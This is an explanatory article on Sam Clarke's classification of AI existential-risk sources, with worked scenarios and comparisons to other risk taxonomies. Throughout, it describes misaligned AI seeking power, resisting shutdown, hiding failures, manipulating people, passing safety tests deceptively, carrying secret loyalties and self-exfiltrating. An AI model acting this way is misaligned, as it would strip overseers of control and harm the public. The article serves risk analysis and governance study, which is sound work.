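# Sam Clarke's "Classifying sources of AI x-risk"

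## What the classification says

Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* is a short post published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 August 2022. It sorts the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) might cause an existential catastrophe. An existential risk, or "x-risk", is roughly a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss on that scale. The classification has four branches: AI systems that seek power for goals nobody intended, AI that worsens other sources of existential risk, AI that worsens the conditions under which such risks grow, and extreme suffering from conflict between powerful AI systems.

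Clarke wrote the post because people had proposed many routes from AI to existential catastrophe and disagreed widely about which mattered most, and he thought a better classification might help to clear things up. He called his classification a "quick attempt", wrote that he did not find it fully satisfying or decisive, and asked for improvements. The post shows it as a tree in a summary diagram and links to a more comprehensive version. Arda (2024) later reprinted the tree in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, as part of a review of AI risk taxonomies.

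Clarke was then at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where he researched the main sources of risk from advanced AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He later became Strategy Manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

Clarke came to the question through a single scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which society gradually hands its decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), he asked how such a world could become permanent. A year later, in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven AI takeover scenarios by how suddenly AI capabilities jump, whether one system or many take over, and what unwanted goals the systems pursue. All of these scenarios would fit inside one branch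 of the later tree. By January 2022 his question was wider. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022), Clarke listed work on the sources of AI x-risk as a kind of strategy research and gave an example of why it matters for policy: if most of the risk comes from misaligned AI agents, governance should concentrate on whoever will build them first.

The work most closely related to the post is *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), an academic paper for a conference in Oxford the week before. The paper covers science, conflict, power, how societies form beliefs, and values. Clarke condensed much of it into the post, sometimes keeping the exact wording, so the paper often has a fuller explanation of a mechanism that the post describes in a line.

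### Catastrophes, sources and risk factors

Clarke's vocabulary draws heavily on the work of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction (both definitions are quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). A catastrophe in this sense need not kill anyone. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord distinguishes extinction (a world without humans), unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a world where civilisation is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value).

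Ord divides dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody does. In an enforced dystopia, some people do and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people do, even though it wastes nearly all of the future's potential.

A source of existential risk is something that could itself cause the catastrophe, such as a pathogen that kills everyone. A risk factor makes catastrophe more likely without being the final cause. The introduction to a Los Angeles Review of Books interview with Ord describes risk factors as things that will not end humanity but could leave it much more susceptible to threats that would. War between great powers is a common example. Humanity might well survive one, but governments might then no longer trust each other enough to deal with such a pathogen.

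Clarke also uses the term s-risk, which he illustrates but does not define. It means a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history.

In those terms the tree looks like this:

- Misaligned power-seeking AI
- AI worsens other sources of existential risk
  - AI-enabled dystopia
    - Stable totalitarianism
    - Value erosion
    - "Lame" future
  - Technology that causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse
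    - Engineered pathogens
    - Full-scale nuclear war
- AI worsens existential risk factors
  - Conflict becomes likelier or more severe
  - Societies get worse at forming beliefs and making decisions
- S-risks from conflict between powerful AI systems

### Misaligned power-seeking AI

Clarke calls misaligned, power-seeking AI the most discussed source of AI x-risk, and the one people remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument is based on instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something because it helps achieve something else. Money, computing hardware and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, and an agent can't achieve its goals once someone switches it off. So an AI agent that can plan well, and whose goals differ from what people intended, has reason to gain power and keep it, and the people who want to correct it are in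 its way. The scenario ends with humanity permanently disempowered. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, presents the same concern as an argument with six premises.

Clarke and Whittlestone attribute the building of agents with the wrong goals to how training works. Developers adjust a system's parameters until it scores well on some objective, but many different goals would produce the same good scores. In their example, developers train AI systems for law enforcement to minimise reported crime. At first reported crime falls, policing seems to be improving, and police forces stop training humans for the work. As the systems grow more capable, they keep reported crime falling by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually they may resist any attempt to shut them down, because human control would send reported crime back up.

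For this to be an existential catastrophe the loss of control has to last, and Clarke's 2020 post is mostly about whether it would. He described five mechanisms:

- Organisations that give up the AI systems fall behind their competitors.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
- The figures look good, so there is honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems.
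- The systems oppose attempts to change them.

Dependence and opposition carry most of the weight, since the other mechanisms might only delay a fix.

There is a good objection to the step from "power is useful for most goals" to "the AI systems we build will seek power". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit it to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most conceivable arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, yet engineers reliably build planes with all of them shut. Developers might similarly select hard against power-seeking, however common it is among conceivable AI systems. Their success would depend on noticing and correcting the behaviour in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Burden and colleagues found the evidence unclear, partly because a system's ability to deceive could improve suddenly while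 its other abilities improve slowly. They concluded that the case for existential risk from misaligned AI remained at least plausible.

### AI that worsens other sources of existential risk

AI systems in this branch may do exactly what their owners want. The catastrophe comes through a dystopia or some other technology, and AI makes it more likely.

Under stable totalitarianism, a small group uses AI to gain unprecedented power over everyone else and holds it for a very long time. The group could gain power suddenly, if its AI is so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The group could also gain power gradually. If automation drives labour's share of income towards zero, the people who own the capital and the AI systems end up controlling the future. To hold on to power, the group could use AI to find and suppress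 opponents. It could also build its aims into the AI systems that run society, which, unlike human officials, can reliably pursue the same goals for as long as they operate.

In value erosion, competition rather than any ruler shapes the future, and humanity ends up essentially powerless even though no AI ever seized control. Clarke and Whittlestone cite Japan as a precedent. It largely eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and kept a samurai-dominated order for over 200 years, until the threat of Western colonisation forced it to readopt guns, along with Western customs that its elite did not want.

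Their example for the future is digital people, computer simulations of people that might be as conscious as biological ones. Biological workers need a minimum of wellbeing to keep competing, but digital workers might not, and they could come under pressure to edit their own preferences until little remained except productivity. The post and the paper differ slightly on what AI contributes. Clarke writes in the post that AI could increase the influence of competition, while Clarke and Whittlestone write in the paper that, in the digital-people case, AI leaves the level of competition unchanged but makes it possible for a competitive future to get worse. Both accounts seem to fit the label, which echoes Allan Dafoe's phrase "value erosion from competition".

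AI could let people fix values, voting mechanisms or other institutions in place for a very long time, and they might choose badly. Clarke calls this a "lame" future or "insufficient reflection", and it can happen without a tyrant or a destructive race. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI tools for moral reasoning could make a lasting difference if they speed up moral progress before people make irreversible decisions, for instance about global norms or the environments digital people live in.

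In a footnote, Clarke matches these scenarios to Ord's kinds of dystopia. Stable totalitarianism is an enforced dystopia, value erosion an undesired one, and the "lame" future a desired one. The last pairing is slightly awkward because Ord describes dystopias as having little or no value, whereas a "lame" future might be quite pleasant and still fall far short of what was possible.

The rest of the branch concerns technologies that could cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse. AI might lead to such technologies by speeding up technical progress or by changing incentives, and Clarke gives an example of each. In the first, faster progress in biotechnology could allow people with relatively little expertise to design or make dangerous pathogens from easily obtained materials. Clarke and Whittlestone add that regulators already struggle to keep pace with new technology, because companies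 know more about it and can pay higher salaries, and that faster science would make this even harder.

The nuclear example is about deterrence. A state that expects its launch sites to survive an attack can wait and retaliate, and its enemies, knowing this, have good reason not to attack. If AI makes the sites easier to find and destroy, that assurance weakens and striking first in a crisis becomes more tempting.

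### AI that worsens risk factors

Clarke names two risk factors, the first of which is conflict. AI could produce new weapons of mass destruction, upset the strategic balance between states, or take over military decisions and get them wrong. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another, and a prediction system that gives a false warning of imminent attack. Keeping humans in charge only partly helps, because the automation around them still forces them to make faster and more complex decisions.

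Very little of this would end humanity directly. Clarke and Whittlestone found it hard to tell a plausible story in which lethal autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe. They worry that conflict erodes the international trust and cooperation that countries need to deal with other dangers. To handle the overlap with the previous branch, Clarke counts a war there, as a source of risk, if it is severe enough to cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Only less severe conflict counts as a risk factor.

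The other risk factor is damage to what Clarke calls epistemic processes, the ways a society produces and spreads information, evaluates claims and makes decisions. Self-interested groups could use AI persuasion tools to gain influence or push harmful ideologies. Even without bad intentions, society could splinter into communities that communicate little with each other if many groups use such tools for many causes, or if everyone's online experience becomes more personalised. People who notice this may stop trusting any source. Clarke and Whittlestone point to vaccine and mask hesitancy during Covid-19, which they think probably reflected low trust in public health advice, and ask what would happen in a deadlier pandemic.

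AI could also push both factors the other way. Machine translation might help countries find common ground, and researchers already use machine learning to track disease outbreaks. In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone expected harm on balance. They saw more investment in AI for conflict than for cooperation, and more reasons for worry than for optimism about how societies would reason. They were judging trends and did not estimate how much either factor adds to existential risk.

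### S-risks from conflict between powerful AI systems

Clarke gives this branch one paragraph and one example, and introduces it cautiously as something "we may also need to consider". Suppose it is possible to create digital people, or other digital beings whose suffering matters morally. An AI system could try to extract a concession from someone who cares about such beings by threatening to create large numbers of them and make them suffer. The system need not be cruel or have any view about suffering, because the threat exploits the other side's altruistic values. Carrying out such threats on a large enough scale would produce the astronomical suffering that the term s-risk refers to.

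Many things have to be true for this to happen. The first is that conscious digital people are possible, which Clarke and Whittlestone consider plausible but do not try to establish. Despite its heading, the branch also includes threats by humans with AI assistance.

### Misuse and competition

The classification spreads misuse, meaning harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, across several branches rather than giving it its own. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen falls under dangerous technology, a regime that uses AI surveillance to make itself permanent falls under dystopia, a propagandist with AI persuasion tools falls under risk factors, and a human blackmailer with AI assistance falls under s-risks.

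Competition is likewise spread across several branches. It is the whole mechanism of value erosion, can push armies to automate decisions too early, and helps explain why organisations would deploy misaligned AI systems despite warnings. Clarke made no branch for structural risk either, although he had published a post in January 2022 on this kind of harm, which arises when AI changes people's incentives and surroundings without malice or malfunction.

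Clarke's classification does not use the word "misuse", but others do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for instance, uses "misuse risks" for existential risks that come from human decisions and actions rather than from autonomous AI. Clarke was not set on avoiding the word, since a year after the post Burden, Clarke and a colleague included catastrophic misuse by humans in their short list of AI x-risks beyond misalignment.

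## Placing a scenario in the classification

Clarke sorted his own examples but gave no rule for sorting new ones. Asking three questions in order is usually enough to classify a new scenario. The questions rest on distinctions in his post, but the procedure is not his.

1. What is the final state? It could be extinction, unrecoverable collapse, lock-in (values, institutions or rulers fixed for a very long time) or suffering on an astronomical scale. If the suffering comes from threats made by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, the scenario goes in the s-risk branch and the sorting stops. If humanity can recover from everything that happens, there is no existential catastrophe, and the scenario describes a risk factor at most.
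2. Does an AI pursuing its own goals bring the final state about? If so, the scenario goes under misaligned power-seeking AI.
3. If not, does AI help to deliver the final blow, or does it only create a condition that makes the blow likelier? Help with the blow goes under other sources of existential risk. A condition goes under risk factors.

The question about the final state is easy to answer too quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disaster could kill billions of people without causing extinction, and that a failure to rebuild by some date does not prove that rebuilding is impossible. Two disasters with similar death tolls can belong in different places in the classification if only one leaves survivors with the knowledge and organisation they need to recover.

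The order of the questions also matters. Suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone with an engineered virus. Clarke contrasts AI that causes a catastrophe "in itself" with AI that worsens other dangers, so the question about the AI's goals comes before the question about how people were killed. Starting with the weapon would make this a pathogen scenario.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

Suppose someone with a little laboratory training uses an AI model to design a virus, releases it, and everyone dies. The model followed its user's instructions and had no plan of its own. Because the virus directly causes the extinction and AI helped to make it, the scenario belongs under other sources, with engineered pathogens.

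This assumes that the model made a real difference. If the attacker would have done just as well with textbooks, AI did not make extinction more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how researchers measure this "uplift" by comparing similar people working with AI and with conventional sources. They add that good results on an information task do not show that anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

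Small changes to the story change where it belongs in the classification. If AI had no part in making the virus, but AI-generated propaganda had already destroyed trust in health authorities and people refused the vaccine that would have saved them, then AI worsened a risk factor. If the AI-designed virus instead kills a tenth of humanity and civilisation rebuilds, the pandemic is also at most a risk factor. The tree has no entry for this case, because it lists pandemics only as a source, though it lists conflict as both a source and a risk factor.

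### A war that AI escalates

In one scenario, two nuclear powers automate their early warning and part of their response. One system mistakes an exercise for an attack and responds, the other side's system reacts to that response, and commanders have minutes to decide. None of the AI systems has the goal of starting a war. Sienicki and Sienicki note that escalation can come from the interaction of automated systems, incomplete information and human decisions.

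In one version, the war becomes a full nuclear exchange and civilisation never recovers. The war is the final blow, so the scenario goes under other sources.

In another version, the war ends in a ceasefire after several cities have been destroyed. The governments stop sharing data on disease outbreaks, and twelve years later a pathogen that they could have contained together kills everyone. Here AI worsened a risk factor. Clarke likewise distinguishes conflict as a risk factor from conflict as "the final blow".

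The two stories, including the software error, are the same until the ceasefire. Someone assessing the early-warning system in peacetime would therefore have to divide its risk between the two branches, although one software repair would reduce both risks.

### A small group seizing power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation, starts from the fact that rulers need other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse. AI systems able to do all of those jobs would remove this check. Forethought describes three ways in which a few people could exploit that:

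- Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders.
- The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to hack the army's robots or to build weapons in secret.

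The plotters might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop the rest from intervening. But the evidence for the mechanism is uneven. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but most of the military routes also depend on fully autonomous forces being in wide use.

The scenario fits stable totalitarianism fairly well. It ends in lock-in, and the takeover is possible because the AI systems obey their masters.

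One difficulty in classifying a coup is its scale. A coup in a single country is a disaster for that country, but it is not an existential catastrophe while the rest of the world remains free to develop differently. Forethought describes two further steps that could make it one. Very rapid progress could let the leading AI country dominate all the others, so whoever seized that country could go on to control the world. The new rulers could then use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals indefinitely. A coup that stops short of this has no obvious place in the tree, unless it makes war more likely or damages the way a society reasons.

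A scenario's classification also depends on whose goals the AI systems have. Forethought considers a coup whose leaders rely on AI systems that are secretly misaligned. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. That outcome belongs under misaligned power-seeking AI, but at the time of the coup even its leaders might not know whether they or the systems would end up in power.

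Secret loyalty makes the distinction even less clear. A secretly loyal system hides its aims, passes its safety tests and seizes power against the wishes of the government that deployed it. That government would consider the system misaligned, even though it does exactly what the executive who ordered it wanted. The procedure classifies this scenario under totalitarianism because a person chose the system's goals, but the same kind of audit for hidden objectives could help to catch both secretly loyal and misaligned systems.

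### Losing influence step by step

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that needs neither a coup nor a plot by AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

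In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them too far. Even destructive ideologies have needed enough living followers to keep them going.

AI could remove this dependence gradually. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. As human work loses its value, people have less to spend, and the economy shifts towards what AI systems and their owners buy. Governments collect their taxes from AI profits and automate their police. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. This can all happen even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

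Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem and use one of these systems to correct another, they may only move the problem from one system to the other. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A country that refuses to automate may also fall behind countries that automate.

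The comparison with oil states supports part of this, since governments do seem to answer less to people whose money they don't need. But it can't show that the loss would be permanent, because oil states still rely on human soldiers and officials.

This scenario fits most naturally under value erosion in the tree, and Clarke's one-sentence description of that entry nearly summarises the later paper. Still, the fit is imperfect in two ways.

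The first problem is that there may be no final blow. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a loss of human influence as existential only once people have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. A society could pass that point without any event that people would call a catastrophe. The loss of influence, which the procedure would call a condition, would then be the catastrophe itself.

The other problem is that disempowerment can end in different ways. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say over the future, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure land, energy or food and may die out. Clarke puts value erosion under dystopia, which implies that people survive, and his entry for extinction is about dangerous technologies. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts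 a 50% chance on a gradual handover that leads to extinction, for instance through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. If scenarios were classified strictly by the immediate cause of extinction, a gradual handover that ended in war would count as war.

Other gradual scenarios belong in different categories. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses two accounts of gradual disempowerment, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's account, AI-caused damage accumulates and weakens society until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. That event is the final blow, and AI mainly makes society vulnerable to it, so most versions of this scenario would go under risk factors.

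### The boundary between source and factor

Mauricio, a commenter on the post, proposed regrouping the classification's two middle branches. One new branch, "long-term AI misuse", would include stable authoritarianism, value erosion from competition and the "lame" future. The other, for risk factors, would include great-power or nuclear conflict, degraded epistemics and other dangerous technology.

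Mauricio thought that dangerous technology clearly belonged with the risk factors, and that the label "AI-enabled dystopia" was broad enough to cover nearly everything in the diagram. He preferred "authoritarianism" to "totalitarianism" because people often define totalitarianism by more specific features, such as large political parties. The coup scenarios support this choice, since a ruler with an AI workforce would have little use for a mass party. He admitted that stable authoritarianism fitted both of his branches, but put it under misuse because he doubted that a regime could become extremely stable without AI.

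Clarke replied the next day that he agreed with most of the suggestions, but he defended his treatment of dangerous technology. He had meant technology that is itself a source of existential risk, such as a pathogen that kills everyone or a nuclear war that leads to unrecoverable collapse. He wrote that his examples could have been clearer and that "admittedly the boundary is fuzzy". Mauricio called this a good point.

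Clarke has the better case on pathogens. If a virus that kills everyone is only a risk factor, it is hard to say what would count as a source. "Misuse" is also an odd name for value erosion, in which competition causes the harm and everyone may be using AI as intended.

The boundary between sources and factors is fuzzy, and better examples would not fix it. A virus might kill half of humanity after war has already wrecked the hospitals, the ports and the grain trade. Civilisation might then collapse for good, though it would have survived either the virus or the war alone. The virus would count as the source and the war as the factor, because the virus came last. If the order were reversed, the labels would swap, even though each event would be just as necessary to the collapse.

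### Chains of events that cross branches

Most detailed scenarios involve more than one branch of the classification. Suppose AI-enabled weapons make two rival states more afraid of each other (a risk factor), and both press their AI companies to move faster. Researchers warn that one company's newest system behaves deceptively in tests, but AI-generated propaganda has taught the public to dismiss such warnings as enemy disinformation (another risk factor). The company cuts its testing short and deploys the system, which is misaligned and eventually takes control.

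The procedure puts this scenario under misaligned power-seeking AI because of how it ends. That classification fairly identifies what finally disempowered humanity, but it leaves out the race. Without the race, the company might have finished its tests and found the fault.

The scenario would fall under other sources if the company found the fault in time but one of the states attacked the other's data centres, and the war escalated until civilisation collapsed. The race occurs in both versions, but the classification has no separate branch for it.

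### Adding up the branches

Some invented numbers show how much a risk factor can matter. Suppose that the probability of existential catastrophe this century is 8% if there is a great-power war and 5% if there isn't. Suppose also, to keep the example simple, that the war itself never delivers the final blow. If the chance of war is 20%, the total risk is

0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 5% = 5.6%.

If AI raises the chance of war to 30%, the total becomes

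0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 5% = 5.9%.

AI has added 0.3 percentage points to the risk through this one factor. The increase is small because a war in this example adds only three points to the risk, and AI makes the war only ten points more likely. This calculation assumes that the war causes the difference between 8% and 5%. If hostility between the states causes both the wars and the reckless AI development, preventing a war would reduce the risk by less than three points.

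Now suppose that only misaligned AI and engineered pathogens ever deliver the final blow. The 5.9% might then divide like this, again with invented numbers:

| Final cause | After a war | Without a war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Total | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.9% |

Estimating how likely each danger is to play a part in a catastrophe gives 3.9% for misaligned AI, 2.0% for pathogens and 2.4% for war. The total of 8.3% is too high because it counts every catastrophe that follows a war twice, once under war and once under whatever directly caused it.

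Sienicki and Sienicki deal with a similar overlap between final states, since humanity might lose its influence and later die out. They use the probability that at least one of the final states occurs, instead of adding their separate probabilities. They also divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't. The probabilities of these two groups can be added because no outcome is in both, even if the same causes contribute to both.

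Assigning each catastrophe to one final cause also avoids the double counting, so the right-hand column adds up to the correct total of 5.9%. But it attributes no catastrophes to war, although preventing every great-power war would cut the total from 5.9% to 5.0%. The war risk can correctly be put at zero, 0.9 or 2.4 percentage points, depending on whether one counts final causes, the risk that prevention would remove, or every catastrophe with a war in its history.

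Engineers keep contributing causes in view with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An "and" joins failures that must all happen, and an "or" joins alternatives. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry. In a fault tree for an AI takeover, the race could appear as a cause of both the shortened tests and the ignored warnings.

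Putting numbers on such a diagram is harder than drawing it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. Assuming independence can cause large errors. If three steps are independent and each has a 10% chance, the whole chain has a 0.1% chance. But if the first step has a 10% chance and each later step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chain has a 2.5% chance, 25 times higher.

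Unlike double counting, gaps in a classification make the total risk estimate too low. Jackson and colleagues warn that a set of models covering only some of the possible scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk. Adding up probabilities for the entries in Clarke's tree would have the same problem, because he offers his pathogen and nuclear scenarios only as examples of dangerous technology.

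## Translating it into other classifications

Most other classifications of AI risk cover roughly the same dangers as Clarke's but sort them by a different question. Clarke asks what would ultimately ruin the future, and whether AI would help cause that directly or only make it more likely. Other people have asked who would be to blame, which social process would be at work, how quickly the damage would build up, or what would have gone wrong in training. If a terrorist designed a virus with an AI model, Clarke would class it as a dangerous technology and someone sorting by blame would class it as misuse, even if they agreed on all the facts.

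The political scientist Allan Dafoe helped write three of the classifications below, in 2019, 2022 and 2025, and no two have the same categories. Presumably he was answering different questions each time rather than changing his mind.

### Who or what is responsible

In 2019 people usually divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structure, meaning the surroundings and incentives that a technology creates. They used the railways of 1914 as an example. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and commit fully. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped start the First World War even though the trains ran as intended.

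The test for separating accident, misuse and structural risks is whether a change in one person's behaviour would have removed most of the danger. The harm was an accident if a more careful engineer would have prevented it, and misuse if a better-motivated user would have. The cause was structural if the risk would have stayed much the same either way.

Most of Clarke's first branch, misaligned power-seeking AI, becomes accident risk under this scheme, while pathogens and totalitarianism are mostly misuse. Structural risk covers several things that Clarke separates, including value erosion and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, broadly accepts the case for the category but warns that people had begun to use the term for somewhat different ideas.

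The three categories overlap a good deal. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone after detecting the victim early enough to brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident with a structural cause, and arguably a result of negligence too. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident needn't excuse anyone, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes.

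Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, found a place for negligence by building a decision tree from three questions: whose actions led to the harm, were those people acting as one, and did they mean it? The tree has six endpoints:

- Nobody in particular is responsible.
- An AI system has a bigger effect on society than its creators expected.
- The creators wanted a big effect, but it turns out worse than they expected.
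- The creators don't care enough about the harm to stop it.
- Criminals use AI as a weapon.
- States use AI as a weapon.

The method comes from fault trees. If the branches at every step cover all the possibilities, the endpoints do too. Critch and Russell admit that covering every possibility is worth little by itself, since sorting AI disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do that.

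Critch and Russell's classification has no separate endpoint for Clarke's first branch. A power-seeking AI from one company might count as "worse than expected", or as indifference if managers had ignored warnings. The endpoint where no single creator is responsible covers events from the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market, to the end of humanity. In Critch and Russell's story of a "production web", automated companies trade increasingly with one another until they have no commercial reason to protect human wellbeing, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The companies' goals come from software that imitated human executives. Anyone placing this story in Clarke's tree has to choose between misaligned AI and value erosion, but it fits the same endpoint in Critch and Russell's classification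 either way, because no single creator is responsible on either reading.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides risks into four areas according to who, if anyone, is the adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms that the system didn't foresee, and structural risks come from interactions in which no single person or system is at fault. The aim is to group risks that need similar defences. For example, restricting access helps against bad users, whereas a misaligned system calls for better training and the kind of monitoring a company might apply to an untrusted employee.

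Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are "not a categorization", because the areas may not cover everything and they overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. They focus on misuse and misalignment because ordinary safety engineering should handle most mistakes, and because structural risks often need new norms or institutions. This focus leaves out value erosion and much of the risk factors branch in Clarke's classification.

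### Which social process is at work

Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, has the list closest in content to Clarke's. It is the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, in which Whittlestone and Clarke wrote the second. Dafoe describes four clusters of extreme risk:

- inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism
- great-power war
- the problems of control, alignment and political order
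- value erosion from competition

The last of these is Clarke's value erosion, and the third contains his first branch. Dafoe widens that third cluster by comparing the control of AI with the old problem of controlling armies, corporations and political parties, which societies have only partly solved.

Dafoe puts war in one cluster whether or not it causes human extinction, so he avoids the awkward boundary between sources and risk factors. His first cluster likewise combines robust totalitarianism, which Clarke treats as a possible final state, with polarisation and manipulation, which Clarke treats as risk factors. Two years earlier, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe had given damage to public reasoning its own heading. He has no cluster for s-risks or an engineered pandemic, and he discusses the lock-in of poor values mainly as a result of competition, which leaves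 out Clarke's "lame" future.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sort risks by the kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race is environmental, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal to the AI systems. Malicious use covers bioterrorism, propaganda and surveillance, so it includes most of the misuse that Clarke spreads across his branches. The AI race covers automated warfare, mass unemployment, dependence on AI, and the possibility that competition among AI systems favours selfish ones.

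Hendrycks and colleagues' organisational category has no counterpart in Clarke's tree. They cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger shuttle, and imagine an AI company that leaks a dangerous model, lets someone steal it, or suppresses its staff's concerns. Clarke would classify each case by what happened next.

Hendrycks and colleagues' category of malicious users also includes people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents. If someone told an agent to destroy humanity and it succeeded, the agent would have the goal its user intended, so it wouldn't be misaligned in the usual sense. This case fits in Clarke's tree only if one classifies it by the weapon the agent used.

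### When and how fast the danger develops

Another classification sorts risks by stage in the life of an AI system. Misalignment arises in training, misuse becomes possible at deployment, and systemic harm develops as AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. Competition can make all of them worse. This scheme is easy to remember and shows when somebody could intervene. It groups Clarke's pathogens and totalitarian regimes under misuse, since both depend on people using a system that already works, and value erosion and runaway military escalation under systemic harm. But the risks may not arrive in that order. A fairly weak model might help someone start a pandemic years before any developer trains a system that could seize power.

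Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes risks by how quickly they unfold. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system with access to nearly all critical infrastructure causes an abrupt catastrophe. The accumulative hypothesis is the slow build-up of damage already described. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2035, deepfakes distort elections, criminals break into household devices, governments of all kinds spy on their citizens, and automated trading makes markets more volatile. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.

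Translating this story into Clarke's categories separates its parts. The deepfakes and the loss of trust are risk factors, and the surveillance could lead to totalitarianism, but the insecure devices and unstable markets have no entry. Kasirzadeh sees the danger in how these problems combine. That is a real disagreement with Ord, whose vocabulary Clarke uses, because Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. The challenge would be stronger if Kasirzadeh said where the critical thresholds lie, because without them it is hard to tell an approaching collapse from a long list of serious but survivable problems.

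Classifying risks by pace also splits Clarke's first branch, because it includes both sudden takeovers and a slow handover of decisions to misaligned systems. An AI-assisted pandemic fits neither hypothesis well, because it would be abrupt but wouldn't need superintelligence.

### What went wrong in training

A scheme from DeepMind's safety researchers covers only misaligned AI, so it can subdivide Clarke's first branch. They use it in *Threat Model Literature Review* to sort accounts of AI catastrophe by technical cause. In specification gaming, training rewards the wrong behaviour, as with the law-enforcement systems that learn to hide crimes. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards given in training were correct, but the system learned a different goal that earned the same rewards, and the difference appears only in new situations.

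The DeepMind scheme also distinguishes two ways the fault could lead to catastrophe, either through systems that seek power or through interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI works with either technical cause. The difference between the causes matters to researchers because correcting the feedback might fix specification gaming but not misgeneralisation. Clarke's single branch doesn't separate the two, although the DeepMind scheme doesn't cover pathogens or dictators.

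### Official and scholarly schemes

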